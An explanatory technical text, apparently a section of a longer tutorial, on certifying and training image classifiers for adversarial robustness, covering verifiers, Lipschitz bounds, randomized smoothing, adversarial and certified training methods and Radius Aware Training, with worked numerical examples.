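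Most of these programs assume that each coordinate can vary within its own range, which fits ℓ∞. An ℓ0 budget instead limits how many pixels change, and five pixels of an MNIST image can be chosen in about 2.4 × 10^12 ways. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the problem by which pixels change. It first bounds the margin over every choice of five pixels by approximating the margin from below with a linear function and subtracting the five largest reductions that single pixels could cause. If this bound is negative, it fixes one of the changed pixels, or restricts some of them to a smaller group, and calculates tighter bounds for each case. Mixed-integer programming handles the cases that remain. At five pixels, this method settled 87% of the questions on fully connected networks and 86% on convolutional ones, compared with 43% and 61% for the best earlier method.

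### How far to trust a verifier

A computer proof can be wrong if the program that produced it has a bug. The 2026 competition awarded 10 points for a right answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one. Eight of the 13 programs had at least one answer marked as incorrect or missing a counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer, and another program had 955, many of them because of a late bug in how it wrote out flips. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code.

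Anyone can check a claimed flip by running the network on it, but a false proof usually comes to light only if another program finds a flip at the same input. One set of competition questions therefore contains hidden flips that standard attacks have trouble finding, so a program that claims to prove there is no flip in those cases must be wrong. Many proofs also assume that the network calculates with exact real numbers. The deployed network rounds at every step, so it can classify an input very close to the boundary differently. A long-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

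### Capping how fast the scores can change

If a margin is 12 and can't fall by more than 5 for each unit that the input moves, no change shorter than 12/5 can bring it to zero. That is the whole idea of a Lipschitz bound. Let m(x) be the predicted class's score minus one rival's score. A Lipschitz constant L of this difference is any number for which

|m(x + r) − m(x)| ≤ L × ‖r‖

holds for every change r. The margin after the change is then at least m(x) − L × ‖r‖, which stays positive as long as ‖r‖ is below m(x)/L. Applying this to every rival gives

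robust radius ≥ the smallest value of m(x)/L over all rivals

For a linear classifier, the smallest valid L is the dual norm of the weights, and with this L the bound equals the radius. The numbers 12 and 5 above come from the linear example with weights (3, 4).

The constant should limit how fast the difference between the two scores can change. Suppose the predicted class's score rises by 3 per unit and the rival's by 2.5, both in the same direction, and the margin is 2. Their difference changes by only 0.5 per unit, so the radius is at least 2/0.5 = 4. If we knew only the two separate limits, we would have to add them, in case the scores moved in opposite directions, and could certify a radius of only 2/5.5 ≈ 0.36.

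For deep networks, the hard part is finding a small L that is certain to be valid. A simple method multiplies the layers' largest stretching factors, since a ReLU never increases a slope. Ten layers that can each double a distance give a factor of 1,024, even if no input is stretched that much by all ten. The two-neuron network is a small example of a loose bound. Its neurons can contribute slopes of 1 and 2, which add up to 3 and certify a radius of 2/3. The steepest slope that occurs is 2, which certifies a radius of 1. This is still half the true radius, because the steep part lies below x = 0, where moving away from the input raises the margin.

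CLEVER, a method that a team at IBM Research presented in 2018, estimates L instead of bounding it. It samples many points near the input in batches, calculates the gradient of the score difference at each point, and records the largest gradient in each batch. It then fits an extreme value distribution to these maxima to estimate the steepest slope nearby, and divides the margin by that estimate.

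CLEVER can overestimate the radius because its samples can miss the steepest part of the margin, so its result isn't a guaranteed lower bound. Suppose the margin is 2 at x = 0 and falls by 1 per unit, except between x = 0.50 and x = 0.51, where it falls by 200 per unit. The prediction flips at about x = 0.51. If CLEVER draws 100 points uniformly at random between −1 and 1, there is a 61% chance that none of them lands in the steep strip. Every recorded slope is then 1, so the estimated constant is also 1. That would put the radius at 2, or at 1 if the estimate stops at the edge of the sampled region, when the true radius is about 0.51.

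Masked gradients also make CLEVER overestimate the radius. If a classifier rounds its input before computing the class scores, nearly every sampled gradient is zero, and the estimate is as large as the method allows, however close the nearest flip is. CLEVER can be useful for quickly comparing similar networks, but its score can be above or below the true radius, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

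### Averaging over noise

Randomized smoothing, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published it in 2019, needs no access to the network's weights. It builds a new classifier, g, from the original one, k. To classify x, g makes many copies of x, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, and outputs the class that k predicts most often among these noisy copies.

Suppose k predicts "cat" for at least a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than one half. To find the certified radius, we calculate how far that share could fall if the input moved by a change r of ℓ2 length d.

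1. The noisy copies of x and of x + r form two round clouds of the same shape, with centres d apart. The further a point lies in the direction of r, the more likely it is to come from the second cloud rather than the first.
2. The worst case for "cat" is therefore a region that covers a share p of the first cloud but lies as far back as possible, away from the second. This region is everything behind a flat wall at right angles to r. (The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, proves that no other region is worse.)
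3. For the region to hold a share p of the first cloud, the wall must stand σ × Φ⁻¹(p) in front of x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share p of the probability below it.
4. The change moves the centre of the cloud a distance d towards the wall. As long as the centre hasn't reached it, more than half of the second cloud is still "cat", and no other class can win.

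The certified radius is therefore

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5 and a top-class probability of p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64 in ℓ2. For a CIFAR-10 image, that guarantees only about 2.9/255 in ℓ∞. More noise doesn't always increase the radius, because noisier copies are harder to classify. For example, if σ = 0.25 gives p = 0.99 and σ = 1 gives p = 0.7, the radii are 0.58 and 0.52.

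Nobody can compute p exactly, so researchers count predictions on random samples and calculate a lower limit for p at a chosen confidence. If all of n samples agree, the limit at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n), and this puts a ceiling on the radius:

| Samples, all agreeing | Lower limit for p | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.35σ |

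With 100,000 samples, σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, the certified radius cannot exceed about 1.9, even if the classifier would give every noisy copy of the image the same label. Using a million samples raises this limit by only 14%. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a test on 1,000 images could include about one false certificate.

The method works for any network that can classify noisy inputs, whatever its size or structure, which is its great advantage over solving constraints. But the certificate applies to g, not k. Suppose k predicts "cat" everywhere except in thin stripes that contain 10% of the noisy copies, and the nearest stripe begins 0.001 from x. Then k has a robust radius of 0.001, while g has a certified radius of 0.64. Szegedy and colleagues' digit network showed a similar contrast between random and chosen changes. Getting the guarantee requires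 deploying g, which means running the network many times on each input. If a paper certifies g but reports the speed or clean accuracy of k, those figures don't describe the certified classifier.

### All changes, or most random ones

Smoothing uses random samples to prove a claim about every change up to a certain length. Other work uses them to estimate a weaker property called probabilistic robustness. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines adversarial robustness at an input as 1 if every change within the budget leaves the prediction correct, and 0 otherwise. Probabilistic robustness is the chance that the prediction is correct after a random change from a stated distribution. If 90% of noisy copies get the right label, the original classifier's probabilistic robustness under that noise is 0.9. The smoothing certificate converts the same 90%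 into a radius, but for the averaged classifier.

Probabilistic robustness can be almost perfect at inputs with a small robust radius. For example, a linear classifier of CIFAR-10 images might have a robust radius of 0.5 in ℓ2 at some input. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value has a typical length of 5.5, eleven times that radius. But only the noise's component directly toward the boundary can change the prediction, and it exceeds 0.5 about once in 3.5 million samples. A test with a million random changes would probably find no flip, while an attack that followed the gradient would find one in a single step.

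Whether the failure rate or the worst case matters more depends on where the changes come from. With camera sensor noise, a failure rate of one in several million may be acceptable, and a worst case that almost never occurs may be irrelevant. But a low failure rate under random noise does not protect a classifier from an attacker who can choose the change.

Even for sensor noise, the estimate depends on the assumed distribution, and engineers rarely know the true one. Wang and colleagues therefore take the lowest probability of a correct prediction over a set of possible distributions. This minimum is no higher than the probability under any single distribution in the set and no lower than adversarial robustness. If the set includes every distribution within the budget, the minimum equals adversarial robustness, because one of those distributions always produces the flip an adversary would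 find.

In practice, they search for a bad distribution by training a mixture of Gaussians to lower the classifier's margin. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, this gave lower estimates than common noise distributions did. They call the estimate conservative, which is true relative to those distributions. But the search can miss a worse distribution, just as an attack can miss a smaller change that flips the prediction, so the true minimum over the set may be lower.

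Some programs in the 2026 verification competition also rely on sampling. NNV offers a statistical mode for large networks, and its developers say that this mode gives only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox samples the inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox gave two wrong answers on one set of 21 questions about networks with only five inputs.

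## Training methods that aim to widen the radius

Ordinary training lowers the loss only at the training inputs, so it does little to move the decision boundary away from them. Methods that aim to widen the radius also calculate a loss for nearby inputs. They may pick those inputs at random, use an attack to search for the ones that raise the loss most, or compute a proven upper bound on the loss over all of them.

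### Random noise

The simplest method adds fresh Gaussian noise to each training input at every step and keeps the label. For a linear classifier with labels y of +1 or −1 and the squared loss (1 − y × f(x))², the average over the noise has an exact formula:

average loss = (1 − y × f(x))² + σ² × ‖w‖₂²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The noise therefore penalizes large weights. Since the ℓ2 radius is |f(x)|/‖w‖₂, smaller weights at the same margin mean a larger radius.

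Training with noise has a weak effect for the amount of noise added, because random changes rarely line up with the weights. Noise also stops helping once the boundary is a few standard deviations away. With σ = 0.1, only about one noisy copy in 740 crosses a flat boundary at distance 0.3, so few training inputs give the network information about that boundary. If the wrong class covers only a thin region close to the input, the noisy copies may never land in it.

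Noise still has some effect, as Carlini and Wagner's test of a defence trained on noisy digits showed.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replace the random change with the worst one inside a budget:

minimise over the weights θ: the average over the data of [ the maximum over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + r, y) ]

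The inner maximisation attacks the current network within a fixed budget, and the outer minimisation trains the network on the changed inputs that the attack finds. For a linear classifier, the inner problem can be solved exactly, because the worst change lowers the margin by ε times the dual norm of the weights. With an ℓ2 budget of 1, weights (3, 4) have a dual norm of 5, so an input with a margin of 12 is trained with the loss at a margin of 12 − 5 = 7.

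A deep network has no such formula, so the inner loop is projected gradient descent. One training step in ℓ∞ goes as follows:

1. Start at a random point within ε of the input.
2. Hold the weights fixed and calculate how the loss changes with each pixel.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value.
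5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Calculate how the loss at the final altered input changes with the weights, and update the weights to lower it.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255. Seven steps can move a pixel by 14/255, enough to reach the edge of the allowed range from most starting points. For MNIST, they used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so the CIFAR-10 recipe takes about eight forward-backward passes per image where ordinary training takes one.

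Step 6 treats the altered input as fixed, although a different set of weights would have led the attack to a different input. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, justifies this if the function is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. In that case, a step down the gradient at that point also lowers the maximum. But a ReLU network is not smooth everywhere, and a seven-step attack finds only an approximate maximum, so Mądry and colleagues rely on experiments. The loss on altered images fell steadily during training. When they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around individual images, the final losses clustered closely, with no outliers. A gradient attack with more restarts is therefore unlikely to find much worse inputs, but an isolated, much higher maximum could still exist.

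Each update pushes the boundary outwards where the attack succeeded, so training with a poor attack pushes it in the wrong places. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the fast gradient sign method at a large budget, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of images that this single step produces but had no resistance to projected gradient descent, a multi-step attack. Small networks trained against the multi-step attack ended up predicting the same class for every input, which gives an unlimited radius but makes the classifier useless.

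### TRADES: accuracy plus stability

Adversarial training in this form uses one loss for two purposes, getting the label right and keeping it the same nearby. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate them:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unchanged inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of the boundary. The earlier example had five inputs with radii 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8, and the classifier got the first one wrong. With a budget of 0.2, the natural error is 20%, the boundary error is 20% and the robust error is 40%.

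Their method, TRADES, has one term for each kind of error. With two classes and labels of +1 and −1, it minimises the average of

φ(y × f(x)) + the maximum over x′ within ε of x of φ(f(x) × f(x′)/λ)

where φ is a loss that falls as its argument grows. The stability term is large when f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs, which means that the boundary runs between x and x′. A smaller λ gives stability more weight. In an artificial example by Zhang and colleagues, letting λ approach zero leads to a classifier that gives every input the same label.

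Suppose φ(a) is 1 − a when a is below 1 and zero otherwise, λ = 1, f(x) = 2, and the worst nearby input has a score of −1. The product of the two scores is −2, so the stability term is 3. If training moves the boundary until the worst score is 0.5, the product is 1 and the term drops to zero. The stability term doesn't depend on the label, so TRADES can also widen the radius around a wrong prediction. If the true label is −1, the term still drops from 3 to zero, and only the accuracy term pushes the prediction towards the correct label.

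For more than two classes, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes the stability term as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions for the original input x and the altered input, which measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. A few steps of projected gradient descent on this divergence produce the altered input. The search has to start slightly away from x because at x the two predictions are identical and the gradient is zero.

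### Why a fixed budget doesn't maximise the radius

Both methods lower a loss within a distance ε, while the radius depends on where the margin crosses zero. Imagine following one input along a single direction. Its margin starts at 1 and falls by 1 per unit, so the radius is 1. Training uses a budget of 2, where the margin is −1, and an update raises that margin to −0.5. Two different updates could do this:

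| | Margin at the input | Margin at distance 2 | Where the margin reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| After update A | 1 | −0.5 | 1.33 |
| After update B | 1 | −0.5 | 0.8 |

Both updates lower the adversarial loss equally, but after update B, a smaller change to the input flips the prediction. The margin now falls faster when the input starts to move and more slowly later.

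Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, prove what a successful update does guarantee, measured by the logit margin:

- If ε is larger than the radius, the update increases an upper bound on the radius. In the example, this is the distance at which the margin reaches −1. The radius itself can shrink.
- If ε is smaller than the radius, the update increases a lower bound. With ε = 0.5, training pushes out the distance at which the margin falls to 0.5. The radius stays above 0.5, but it can still drop from 1 to 0.7 if the margin falls steeply further out.
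- If ε equals the radius, the update increases the radius.

A single budget can't equal the radius of every input, and each radius changes during training. Ding and colleagues followed 500 CIFAR-10 training images and estimated their ℓ2 radii with a 1,000-step attack. After ordinary adversarial training with a budget of 2.5, 37.8% of the images still had a radius below 0.05, while others had radii well above 2.5. Training widened the radii of inputs that were already easy but made little progress on the hard ones, as the theory predicts.

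The theory also explains why large budgets can make training fail. At the start, nearly every radius is close to zero, so a large budget far exceeds them. With a fixed ℓ∞ budget of 24/255, the CIFAR-10 network never exceeded about 11% accuracy, barely better than guessing. The same network trained successfully when the budget grew from zero to 24/255 over the first 50 passes through the data.

### MMA training: lowering the loss at the flip point

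Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training aims to widen the radius directly. The radius is itself the solution of a minimisation problem, so it isn't obvious how it responds to a change in the weights, but a short argument shows how.

1. Let r* be an input's smallest flip. At x + r*, the margin is zero.
2. Change the weights slightly, and let Δ be the resulting change in the margin at that same point. If Δ is positive, the point no longer lies on the boundary and the network classifies it correctly.
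3. To reach the boundary again, the input has to move a little further. The quickest way down lowers the margin by G per unit of distance, where G is the dual norm of the margin's gradient at the flip point.
4. The extra distance is therefore Δ/G.

So for small updates,

change in radius ≈ (change in the margin at the flip point) / G

To increase an input's robust radius, training should raise the margin at the flip point, the nearest point where the prediction changes, by lowering the loss there. Raising the margin at the original input may barely increase the radius. In the linear example with w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 2), the ℓ2 flip point is (1.56, 0.08) and the radius is 2.4. Raising the second weight to 4.1 adds 0.2 to the margin at x, but only 0.008 at the flip point. Dividing 0.008 by the norm of w, which is 5, gives an estimated radius gain of 0.0016, close to the exact gain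 of 0.0014. Multiplying w and b by 10 leaves the margin at the flip point at zero, so the estimate is correctly zero.

Ding and colleagues turn this into a training method in which each input has its own budget:

1. Split the batch into images that the network currently gets right and images that it gets wrong.
2. For an image it gets right, run projected gradient descent with the radius stored from the last time the image came up. Then search along the line through the result, by bisection, for the point where the margin is zero.
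3. Store the new distance as that image's budget.
4. If the distance is below a ceiling d_max, train on the flip point with the correct label. If it is above, leave the flip point out.
5. For an image it gets wrong, train on the unaltered image.

The weight update also includes the ordinary loss on unaltered images, weighted one third, with the flip points weighted two thirds. Without it, the loss became so flat around each image that the flip points were hard for the attack to find. The ceiling replaces the fixed budget, and its exact value matters less than the budget's did. Ding and colleagues still got a working network with a ceiling of 32/255 in ℓ∞, since images that can't reach that radius keep a smaller budget. In the test on 500 images, MMA left 20.4% of them with a radius below 0.05.

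The derivation assumes that the attack has found the smallest change that flips the prediction. If a smaller one exists elsewhere, training pushes the boundary back in one place while the radius stays the same. MMA also leaves out the division by G, so it doesn't account for how steeply the margin falls at each image. Although MMA aims at the right quantity, it did worse than ordinary adversarial training in a later comparison using AutoAttack, with 44% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 against 53%. It was also behind at the other four budgets.

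### DyART: how fast the boundary moves at each input

That comparison comes from Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*. They treat training as continuous movement and define the speed of the boundary at an input as the rate at which the input's radius grows, so a negative speed means the boundary is approaching. The speed equals the rate of change of the margin at the flip point divided by G, as above, and Xu and colleagues prove this for ℓ∞ as well.

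They used the formula to examine a single step of adversarial training on two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks, one trained normally until then and the other adversarially. They looked at images in the batch used for the update that the network classified correctly but whose radius was below 8/255. The step moved the boundary closer to 28.8% of these images in one network and 29.4% in the other. All inputs share the same weights, so an update that helps one can hurt another. The boundary may move away from an image again in a later step, so these figures don't mean that adversarial training fails for 29% of images.

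Their method, DyART, gives each radius R a cost and minimises the total:

cost(R) = exp(−αR)/α for R below a cut-off r₀, and zero beyond it

The loss falls as the radius grows, and it falls fastest where the radius is small, so inputs with small radii get more weight. Suppose an update would move the boundary 1 unit closer to input A and 2 units farther from input B. With equal weights, the update lowers the total loss, so training may make it. But if A's radius is so much smaller than B's that A has three times the weight, the update raises the total loss and training avoids it.

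In practice the weighting is milder. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues use α = 3 and a cut-off of r₀ = 16/255, so the weight, exp(−αR), falls only from 1 for an input on the boundary to 0.83 for one just inside the cut-off. Most of the selectivity comes from ignoring inputs beyond the cut-off and from dividing by G, which MMA doesn't do.

Finding flip points at every training step takes a lot of computation, because the nearest boundary may be with any of the incorrect classes. DyART replaces the highest score among those classes with a smooth approximation that is never lower than the true value. This places the approximate boundary slightly closer to the input than the real one, and the computation needed to find it doesn't grow with the number of classes. The search takes 20 iterations. Only correctly classified inputs have a radius to increase, so training starts with 10 ordinary passes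 through the data.

DyART penalizes movement of the decision boundary towards fragile inputs more heavily, but it doesn't set the boundary's speed at each input. In the normally trained network, among images with radii below 4/255, the share that the boundary approached fell by about half, from 29.2% to 15.3%. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was about 1.5 percentage points higher than with ordinary adversarial training.

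### Training for certificates

Adversarial training can give a network large radii that no verifier can prove in a reasonable time. Certified training puts a proof method into the loss, so that the network learns to be easy to verify.

Interval-bound training calculates the lowest margin that interval arithmetic allows within the budget, and applies the loss to that bound as if it were the network's output. The two-neuron network from the verification example has margin 6 + h₁ − 2h₂, with x = 0 and ε = 1.5. An attack finds a lowest margin of 0.5, so adversarial training uses the loss of a correct prediction, while interval training uses the loss of an error because the interval bound is −1. Interval training then shrinks the weights that widen the intervals until the bound becomes positive.

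The drawback is that interval bounds ignore how changes in different neurons can offset each other. Removing the neuron h₁ from the example cuts the true radius from 2 to 1 but leaves the interval bound at 2 − 2ε, so the loss does not favor keeping a neuron that doubles the radius.

The loosest bounds have worked best for training, though one might expect tighter ones to produce better networks. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the smoothness of the loosest bounds, because with tighter bounds the loss can jump as the weights change, which makes it hard to minimise.

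Newer methods mix the two losses. One of them, CC-IBP, applies the loss to a weighted average of the margin under attack and the interval bound:

mixed margin = (1 − α) × margin under attack + α × interval bound

In the example, α = 0.2 gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.2. The method reduces to adversarial training at α = 0 and interval training at α = 1. Values in between give more accuracy than interval training but make robustness somewhat harder to prove. The mixed margin isn't a valid bound, so certifying the trained network requires a separate verifier, which usually uses branch and bound.

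**Lipschitz-constrained layers** limit, by design, how fast the scores can change as the input moves. If every layer stretches ℓ2 distances by a factor of at most 1, so does the whole network, and the difference between two scores can change by at most √2 per unit of distance. A margin of 1 between the top two scores therefore certifies an ℓ2 radius of 1/√2, or about 0.71, without a search or a verifier. Training cannot inflate the margins by scaling up the weights, so raising a margin also raises the certified radius.

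The usual way to enforce the limit is to divide each layer's weights by its largest stretching factor. If a layer stretches one direction by 2 and another by 0.5, dividing by 2 leaves factors of 1 and 0.25. After ten such layers, the weaker direction has shrunk to about a millionth of its original size, and any information in it is lost. To avoid this, some designs use layers that keep every length unchanged. Ding and colleagues wrote in 2018 that limiting the whole network often harms accuracy, while penalizing steepness only at the training inputs is too local to control the radius. De Palma notes that Lipschitz bounds and randomized smoothing both work best in ℓ2.

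**Smoothed classifiers** need training that raises p, the share of noisy copies of an input that the underlying network assigns to the top class, because their certified radius grows with p. Noise augmentation raises p directly by training the network to classify the kind of noisy copies that determine the smoothed classifier's prediction. It is a weak way to widen the radius of the network itself.

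Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier first searches for a shift of the input that lowers p, the average probability of the correct class over many noisy copies, then trains on noisy copies of the shifted input. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a shift of 0.25 in ℓ2 could reduce p to 0.78, so the shifted input can reveal weaknesses that the original does not. An ordinary attack on the underlying network would be a poor substitute because it could end in a thin region of the wrong class whose effect the averaging already removes. The method needs a lot of computation because ten attack steps with four noisy copies each take 40 passes before the weights change.

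**Learning from a robust teacher** is the most recent approach. Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certified ones and resist attacks better, but they are hard to verify. De Palma trains such a network as a teacher, then trains a student network with a certified loss and an extra penalty. The penalty compares the student's features (the values that enter its last layer) with the teacher's features for the unaltered image. For each student feature, it uses the CC-IBP mixture of the value under attack and the interval bounds.

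Suppose the teacher's value for one feature is 1, and the student's value is 1.2 under attack, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.0. With α = 0.5, the mixed interval runs from 0.7 to 1.6. The end farther from the teacher's value is 1.6, so the penalty is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. Training can reduce the penalty by bringing the student's features closer to the teacher's or by tightening the interval. De Palma reports that students are far easier to certify than their teachers, and that the method depends on the teacher being robust.

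Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compute the bounds without the teacher. Their loss, AD-CERT, combines the interval loss on the true label with a term that compares the teacher's class probabilities for the unaltered image with the student's probabilities under attack. They prove that this term amounts to adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. On ambiguous images, these labels require less certainty from the student than hard labels do. If the teacher gives an image 70% "horse" and 30% "deer" and the student under attack gives 50% to each, the gradient on each class score has size 0.2. With the hard label "horse", it would be 0.5, and it would persist until the student was certain.

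Training with a teacher's probabilities instead of its features raised certified accuracy by up to 5.40 percentage points in tests. This is the difference between two ways of using a teacher, so it doesn't measure the benefit of having one. The teacher adds only one forward pass to each training step, but it must be trained first.

### Radius Aware Training: separating right from wrong

*RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the radius to detect a network's mistakes, whereas the methods above try to widen it. Yan and Weng found that wrongly classified images tend to lie closer to the decision boundary than correctly classified ones, so a small radius can be a sign that the prediction is wrong.

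A warning system has to estimate the radius quickly for every new input. Yan and Weng propose two estimators for the ℓ∞ radius. Both calculate a gradient once, then move every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction lowers confidence in the predicted class.

RR-BS uses doubling and bisection, the same search that turns a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm one, to find how far to move the input. It takes one backward pass and 25 forward passes.

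RR-Fast estimates the radius without the search. It takes one step of 0.01 along the same direction and measures how fast the score gap to each rival class shrinks. Dividing each gap by that rate gives the distance at which the gap would reach zero if the scores changed linearly. The estimate is the smallest of these distances, and computing it takes one backward pass and two forward passes.

RR-BS and RR-Fast give different results for the classifier f(x) = x₁² + x₂ from the DeepFool example. At (1, 0.25), the direction is (−1, −1), and the score after a move of t is 1.25 − 3t + t². RR-BS finds the crossing at t = 0.5, which is the true ℓ∞ radius here. RR-Fast measures a score of 1.2201 at t = 0.01, calculates that the score falls by 2.99 per unit of t, and estimates the radius as 1.25/2.99 = 0.42. RR-BS returns an upper bound because it finds a point where the prediction changes. RR-Fast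 never checks whether the prediction changes, so its estimate can be too high or too low.

Rough estimates are good enough for ranking inputs. On CIFAR-10, RR-Fast processed 825 images per second, compared with 60 for RR-BS and 18 for the FAB attack, and it detected errors almost as well. Neither RR-Fast nor RR-BS is precise enough for its estimates to be reported as measured radii.

#### Why a wide radius around a wrong answer is no benefit

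Yan and Weng first tried ordinary adversarial training, and one of their experiments shows why widening every radius doesn't help. These are the median ℓ∞ radii, in units of 0.0001, with pixels presumably running from 0 to 1:

| Training | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions | Chance of ranking a correct prediction above a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.91 | 1.67 | 82.9% |
| Adversarial | 33.38 | 4.91 | 82.5% |

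Adversarial training nearly quadrupled the radius of correct predictions and nearly tripled that of wrong ones. The two groups' radii overlapped as much as before, so the radius was no more useful for finding mistakes.

A wide radius means that an attacker has to make a larger change to turn a correct prediction into an error, but also that small changes will not correct a wrong prediction. If a network labels a ship as an aeroplane, and the label holds under every change up to 8/255, a second photograph with slightly different noise will probably get the same wrong label. A monitor that accepts predictions with large radii will not catch this error.

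Radius Aware Training treats the two cases in opposite ways:

- If the network gets a training image right, find a nearby change that raises the loss and train on the altered image. This is adversarial training.
- If the network gets it wrong, find a nearby change that lowers the loss and train on that image instead. If a tiny change already corrects the prediction, the loss is small and there is little pressure to move the boundary further.

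The network may therefore leave difficult images just on the wrong side of the boundary, where their small radius helps identify them as misclassified. The full objective adds the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The perturbation budget is 0.001, about a thirtieth of 8/255, and the change comes from a single gradient step, so the method isn't a defence against a serious attacker.

#### How much detection improves

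The main measure is the area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC. Coverage is the share of predictions kept, starting with the most confident, and risk is the error rate among them. AURC is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. If four predictions, ranked from largest radius to smallest, are right, right, wrong and right, the error rates for keeping the first one, two, three and four are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.146. If the wrong prediction had the smallest radius, the average would be 0.0625. Even with perfect ranking, AURC is zero only if the classifier makes no errors.

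Yan and Weng report reductions in AURC of up to 29.3%. That figure matches the result for ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, where AURC was 0.00509 for a normally trained network using its highest class probability as the confidence score and 0.00360 for RAT with RR-BS. At a threshold that catches 95% of errors, the share of correct predictions also rejected fell from 38.2% to 16.6%. AURC fell by more for WideResNet-28, from 0.00443 to 0.00160.

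Ordinary adversarial training may achieve much of this improvement without RAT's special objective. With WideResNet-28 and the radius as the score, it lowered AURC from 0.00408 to 0.00188, while RAT lowered it to 0.00160 at the same small budget. The difference between the two methods is smaller than the variation across runs. The gain from adversarial training conflicts with the experiment in the table above, where it didn't improve the ranking, so its value for detecting errors seems to depend on the network and the data.

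On ImageNet, the radius was a worse error signal than class probabilities. RAT with RR-BS had an AURC of 0.0719, compared with 0.0697 for an ordinary network using class probabilities. RAT did best with class probabilities, at 0.0650, but longer training may explain part of that gain, because Yan and Weng trained a pretrained network for another 80 passes through the data. The evidence for the radius as an error signal is therefore good on small images but weak on large ones.

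### Objectives, costs and settings

Ordinary training uses one forward and one backward pass per input at each step. The table lists what each method adds to this, with each forward and backward pair counted as one pass.

| Method | What it optimises | Extra cost per step | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Loss on noisy inputs | Almost none | σ |
| Adversarial training | Loss at the worst input found within ε | One pass per attack step (7 on CIFAR-10, 40 on MNIST) | ε, number and size of steps |
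| TRADES | Loss on the original input, plus the largest change in prediction found within ε | One pass per attack step, plus one for the altered input | ε, λ, attack steps |
| MMA | Loss at each input's smallest known flip, plus ordinary loss | One pass per attack step, forward passes for bisection, and one pass for the flip point | d_max, share of ordinary loss |
| DyART | A cost that falls as the radius grows, plus ordinary loss | 20 search iterations and one pass for the flip point | α, r₀, weight of the cost |
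| Interval-bound training | Loss at a proven lower bound on the margin | About one pass, to track both ends of each interval | ε |
| CC-IBP | Loss at a mixture of the attacked margin and the interval bound | The attack plus the interval bounds | ε, α |
| Lipschitz-constrained layers | Ordinary loss, with a cap on how fast scores change | Rescaling each layer | The cap, type of layer |
| Adversarial training of a smoothed classifier | Average loss over noisy copies of a shifted input | Attack steps times noisy copies, plus training on several copies | σ, ε, number of copies |
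| Distillation for certificates | Certified loss, plus distance from a robust teacher | The attack, the interval bounds and one forward pass of the teacher, which needs training first | ε, α, weight of the teacher |
| Radius Aware Training | Higher loss nearby for correct predictions, lower loss nearby for wrong ones, plus ordinary loss | About two passes | ε (0.001) |

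## How much training has enlarged the radius

Comparing exact radii before and after training shows most clearly how much they have grown, but computing them is practical mainly for small networks. For larger networks, most of the evidence is robust accuracy under strong attacks.

### An exact comparison on a small network

In 2017, Carlini and colleagues used the verifier Reluplex to measure the effect of Mądry's adversarial training. They trained a small MNIST network twice, once normally and once adversarially. The network had 24 neurons in each layer and about 20,000 weights, and the normal version was 97% accurate. For each of ten test images, they looked for the smallest ℓ∞ change that would make the network predict each of the nine wrong digits, giving 90 cases for each version.

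Each search began with a flip from the Carlini–Wagner attack. Bisection with Reluplex then narrowed the shortest distance to within 0.001.

The search finished for both networks in 35 cases. In these cases, the mean shortest distance was 0.039 for the ordinary network and 0.165 for the adversarially trained one, about 4.2 times as far. (The paper calls this an improvement of 423%, but 0.165 is 423% *of* 0.039, so the increase is 323%.) No future attack can find a shorter distance for these images and networks. In 7 of the 35 cases, the distance was shorter for the adversarially trained network, by 12.8% on average.

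These are distances to a chosen digit, and an image's robust radius is the shortest of its nine distances. The mean can grow while the radius stays the same: if the distances to two wrong digits go from 0.03 and 0.05 to 0.03 and 0.25, their mean rises from 0.04 to 0.14, but the radius is still 0.03.

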